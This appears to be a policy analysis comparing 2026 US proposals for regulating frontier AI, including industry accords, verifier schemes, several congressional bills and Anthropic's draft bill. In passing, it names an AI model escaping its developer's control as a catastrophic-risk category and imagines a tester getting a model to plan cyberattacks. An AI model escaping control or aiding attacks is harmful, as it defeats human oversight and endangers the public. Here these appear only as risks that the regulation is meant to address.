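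Even with a single national regulator, developers would face several authorities, because privacy law, competition law and the laws of other countries would continue to apply. For only one authority to have the power to stop a model in the United States, Congress would have to take that power away from all the others.

### Three executives' proposals

The heads of three leading developers each published a proposal within about five weeks of one another in mid-2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the proposals to three existing institutions. All three executives want outside testing before release and a body that can limit access to dangerous models, but they disagree about who should make the final decision.

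Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release immediately. Congress would normally fund such an agency, and the President and the courts could restrain it. If developers captured the agency, it would let dangerous models through unless another authority kept its own power to block them. A president who captured it could use it against a company he disliked, and the company would depend on the courts for protection.

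Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers and gets most of its money from their fees. Developers would fund the AI version, and the federal government would oversee it. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model. The Securities and Exchange Commission can overturn FINRA's disciplinary decisions, so a developer might be able to appeal in a similar way.

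Industry funding keeps such a body independent of annual budgets but gives it a reason to please the firms that pay, a problem the Office of Thrift Supervision also had. The federal overseer could correct a lenient review only if it had enough experts of its own to notice the mistake.

Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes a forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and any country or company that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. No court could overturn the forum's decisions for every member, so a country that objected would have to negotiate or leave. A forum led by one government could also come to serve that government's interests. European lawmakers who called Commerce's power over Fable 5 a "kill switch" would have reason to worry about a forum that could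 cut off whole countries.

Axios notes that large developers already have the lawyers and security teams to get through certification, while start-ups would find it much harder. Critics therefore fear the rules would entrench the biggest companies. The executives' agreement that testing is needed is still informative, because testing would delay their own products.

### Private regulators that compete

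*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a "regulatory market", a scheme between a single agency and an industry body. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would supervise them and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

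Private verification would let a government judge results without knowing how to achieve them. This helps because a government may struggle to hire people who can inspect a frontier model, while a private firm can pay them more. Under a related proposal, the original 2025 version of California's bill SB 813, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence against lawsuits over harm from its model. That would have weakened lawsuits as a check on developers, which is a serious problem if the certifier is lenient.

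Competition restrains an overly strict verifier because its customers can leave. If a developer can try three verifiers and needs only one approval, the "any can clear" rule applies, and almost no safe model stays blocked. But with the error rates used earlier, nearly half of the dangerous models would get through. A government could limit this by making developers disclose every verifier's report, including rejections.

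Developers' ability to shop around also gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. Suppose that a lenient reputation brings a verifier $20 million a year in extra fees, and that losing its licence would cost it $200 million. Leniency then pays unless the verifier has more than a 10% chance each year of losing the licence. If only a disaster can expose a lenient verifier, and the yearly chance of one is 2%, the expected loss is $4 million a year. If the government rechecked each verifier's work every second year and caught leniency one time in four, the average yearly chance of losing the licence would be 12.5%, and the expected loss would be $25 million a year, which is more than the extra fees.

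*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment that tested this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

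The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also simpler than deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But the experiment is good evidence that private auditors can be honest if the company they inspect doesn't choose or pay them. In a regulatory market, that rule would remove much of the competition for clients.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, also uses licensed private verifiers. According to the bill's text on Representative Lori Trahan's website, each applicant for a licence would propose its own methods for assessing developers, and an under secretary in the Commerce Department would decide whether they were adequate. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier proved that it had identified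 the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

That exception gives a verifier a reason to record every doubt. None of the grounds for revocation deals directly with a verifier that demands too much. Customers would push verifiers towards leniency, and the risk of losing the licence would push them towards caution. The pressure from customers would be more frequent, because they pay every year and failures that reveal a verifier's mistake are rare.

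Verifiers could also come under pressure from the government. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary, so a president who controlled the department could threaten to revoke the licence of a verifier whose findings he disliked. The list of grounds for revocation would make that harder, and expert panels would advise on licences. Their advice would be a stronger check if the department had to publish it.

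### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred to have companies supervise themselves. In March 2026 the White House wanted Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. On 29 September the President and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

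In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). The Force soon told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

On 3 December the Force's members agreed on dates with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its controls, and an independent committee of its board should aim to meet to review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

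Hiring auditors is much faster than passing legislation. The companies had four weeks to hire theirs, whereas a new regulator would need months just to write its rules. An auditor who finds a serious problem in January could prevent harm before Congress votes on a bill.

But each company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did. The accord is also nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argues that voluntary promises are hard to keep because companies that put safety first risk falling behind their competitors (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups called for mandatory audits and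 government-set standards.

The accord gives nobody a new power to block a model, so it can't itself cause a wrongful block. But its requests aren't entirely voluntary, because the government that coordinates it also controls export licences and military contracts, and has used both against Anthropic.

### The bills before Congress

By early December, three bills had proposed a new regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act and Schiff's MONITOR Act. Other proposals would give power to other departments or a court.

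| Proposal | Who examines the models | Who can stop one |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditors that the companies hire | Nobody, under the accord itself |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | Secretary of Commerce |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Secretary of Commerce |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The new Commerce regulator, which must approve each release |
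| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security receives incident reports | Department of Homeland Security |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA, for a limited time |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Models would have to meet government standards before developers released them or used them internally. The regulator could also limit how quickly a developer increased its models' capabilities and require humans to supervise AI systems that do AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, so victims could sue even if the regulator had been lax.

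The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, also promise due process and leave states free to adopt stricter rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other provisions would take 18 months to apply. If the bill became law in March 2027, the full system would start in September 2028. Until then, the government could stop models but would lack most of the testing that should inform its decisions.

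The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, would require the most approvals. A developer would need permission for every release of an advanced model, so an agency could block a release by doing nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could normally release a model without permission unless an agency intervened. The July version allows the Secretary to suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

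The July bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It would allow some risk, since verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large each is.

This test is sensible in principle but may be hard to apply. Say a model offers $10 billion in benefits and could contribute to a cyberattack that does $500 billion in damage. At a 1% chance of the attack, the expected damage is $5 billion and the model passes. At 3%, it is $15 billion and the model fails. Current tests probably can't distinguish reliably between 1% and 3% for an event that has never happened.

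The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The department would have to consult Commerce and intelligence officials but would not need their consent. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Act covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before. Read literally, the revenue requirement would exclude a new model on the day of its release, unless a court counted all versions of a product as one system.

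In 2025, two senators proposed that the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models before developers could sell them, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported. Most of these proposals rely on one main federal authority, but they choose different ones, so passing several would add to the overlap. A developer might then need to satisfy Commerce, Homeland Security and the NSA, each with its own reason to stop a release. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in AI laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain while different parties control Congress and the White House.

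### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic took a different approach in a draft bill it showed to lawmakers in October. The draft uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion as the FRONTIER Act, but the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal department, agency or officer could suspend it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

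Axios had described Amodei as wanting an agency that could block a release immediately. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected the framework the company published in June, the month Commerce made it shut down Fable 5. A company that has just received an order it considers unjustified has a private interest in making such orders harder to issue, but it may still be right about the danger.

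*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. Bullock considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write rules, but he adds that these are the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked. The newsletter itself rejects the draft because it would displace important state laws and offer little enforcement in return. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might even make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today.

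Whether a judge would stop a model depends largely on how the judge reads "imminent". Suppose officials believe a model has a 20% chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, twice the threshold. A judge who thought "imminent" meant "more likely than not" would still refuse to stop the model. Congress could avoid this by specifying how likely the harm has to be, and accepting a lower probability when the potential harm is greater.

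### When a regulator blocks a model on disputed evidence

Suppose a tester finds a way to make a new model plan cyberattacks, and the government blocks the model the same day. The developer replies that older models can do the same, and later turns out to be right. How long the mistaken block lasts depends on what the regulator must do after imposing it. The next table compares two existing powers with Anthropic's draft and a regulatory market.

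| | Commerce's export order | EU AI Office | Anthropic's draft | Competing verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | None | None for the whole case | The judge's timetable | Depends on the licence |
| Reasons owed | None to the public | Written reasons | Evidence of imminent mass harm | The verifier's findings |
| Independent retest | Not required | Optional, by outside experts | By registered evaluators | By a rival verifier |
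| Route of appeal | Courts, on narrow grounds | EU courts | A higher court | The licensing agency |
| Expiry of the order | None | None automatic | When a court lifts it | When a rival approves the model |

The export order offers the developer the least protection. Bullock objects that Commerce gave Anthropic no due process over Fable 5, which he calls a serious problem even if the order was justified (see LawAI). The control ended after 18 days because Anthropic and Commerce reached a deal; no rule required it to end then.

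Anthropic's draft would probably prevent the mistake, provided the judge looked closely at the comparison with older models. It would also require the government to show its evidence to someone outside the executive branch. Competing verifiers would also quickly end a wrongful block that a verifier had imposed, but they could not lift an order from Commerce.

The three Commerce bills differ in whom the developer could call as a witness if the Secretary blocked a model. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, private verifiers would examine the model, and if the Secretary blocked it against a verifier's advice, the developer could show that advice to a court. Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators would work for the government, which would also have issued the order. They would know the model better because they would be inside the company, but they might be reluctant to contradict the Secretary.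 Congress could protect them by making their report part of the court's record before the Secretary saw it.

Most of these designs lack a time limit, but the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, has one. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would get 30 days to review a model before its release, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but they could release the model if the government failed to finish on time. The limit protects developers from a slow review, but correcting a mistaken recommendation would still require a retest or an appeal.

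### When a regulator clears a dangerous model

Suppose an evaluator makes the opposite mistake and misses a model's ability to break into hospital networks. The developer releases the model, and a researcher reports the danger a month later.

| | Commerce's export powers | EU AI Office | Anthropic's draft | Competing verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit for responding | None | None | 72 hours for an evaluator to report an imminent risk | Depends on the licence |
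| Reasons owed for inaction | None | None to the public | The evaluator's report goes to Commerce | The verifier may have to defend its work |
| Independent retest | Not required | Independent scientists can raise an alert | Periodic | Only if the government rechecks |
| Who else can act | States and foreign regulators, within limits | Privacy and competition authorities, under their own laws | No other federal body can suspend the model | The licensing agency |
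| Expiry of the clearance | No clearance exists | No clearance exists | None automatic | When the certificate needs renewal |

The protections that shortened a wrongful block help much less here, and some make matters worse. Under Anthropic's draft, the researcher would have to persuade the Commerce Department, because no other federal authority could suspend the model. If the department were captured or disagreed, the case would never reach a judge. The draft would also displace some state laws on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), so states might not learn of the danger either. Letting a second agency or a group of states ask the same judge for an order would fix much of this without letting any of them block a model on their own.

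The NSA's time limit has a similar drawback. If the agency could complete ten reviews in 60 days and developers submitted 15 models, five would reach the market unreviewed. Developers might even submit models at busy times to avoid review. Congress could let another agency take over a late review, or allow only a limited release until the NSA finishes.

One weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that it would scrutinize smaller developers less. In the July version, the licensed verifiers assess only companies that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A developer that had spent $8 billion would need an outside audit of whether it followed its own safety framework, but not the fuller assessment of whether its precautions were adequate. The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which keeps the regulator from extending its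 reach but also from responding when dangerous models become cheaper to build.

Homeland Security could order a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act if the hospital attacks came from a covered system. The Act would be less useful for dangers that appear before release, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that the operator offers to others. It might not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face.

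Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would have the best chance of catching the danger early, since they could watch a model inside the company before anyone used it. But evaluators who spend years in one company may trust its engineers too much, as bank supervisors sometimes do with the managers they see every day. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, and so would having their work rechecked by people who took no part in the first review and would not be embarrassed to find a mistake.

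Even a timely warning is useless if nobody knows how to respond to it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks what evidence would justify an emergency shutdown, who could order it, and whether anyone had practised it. A regulator could test the answers by running a drill with each developer. If the developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the drill would also show that no regulator could recall the copies under any of the designs in this section.
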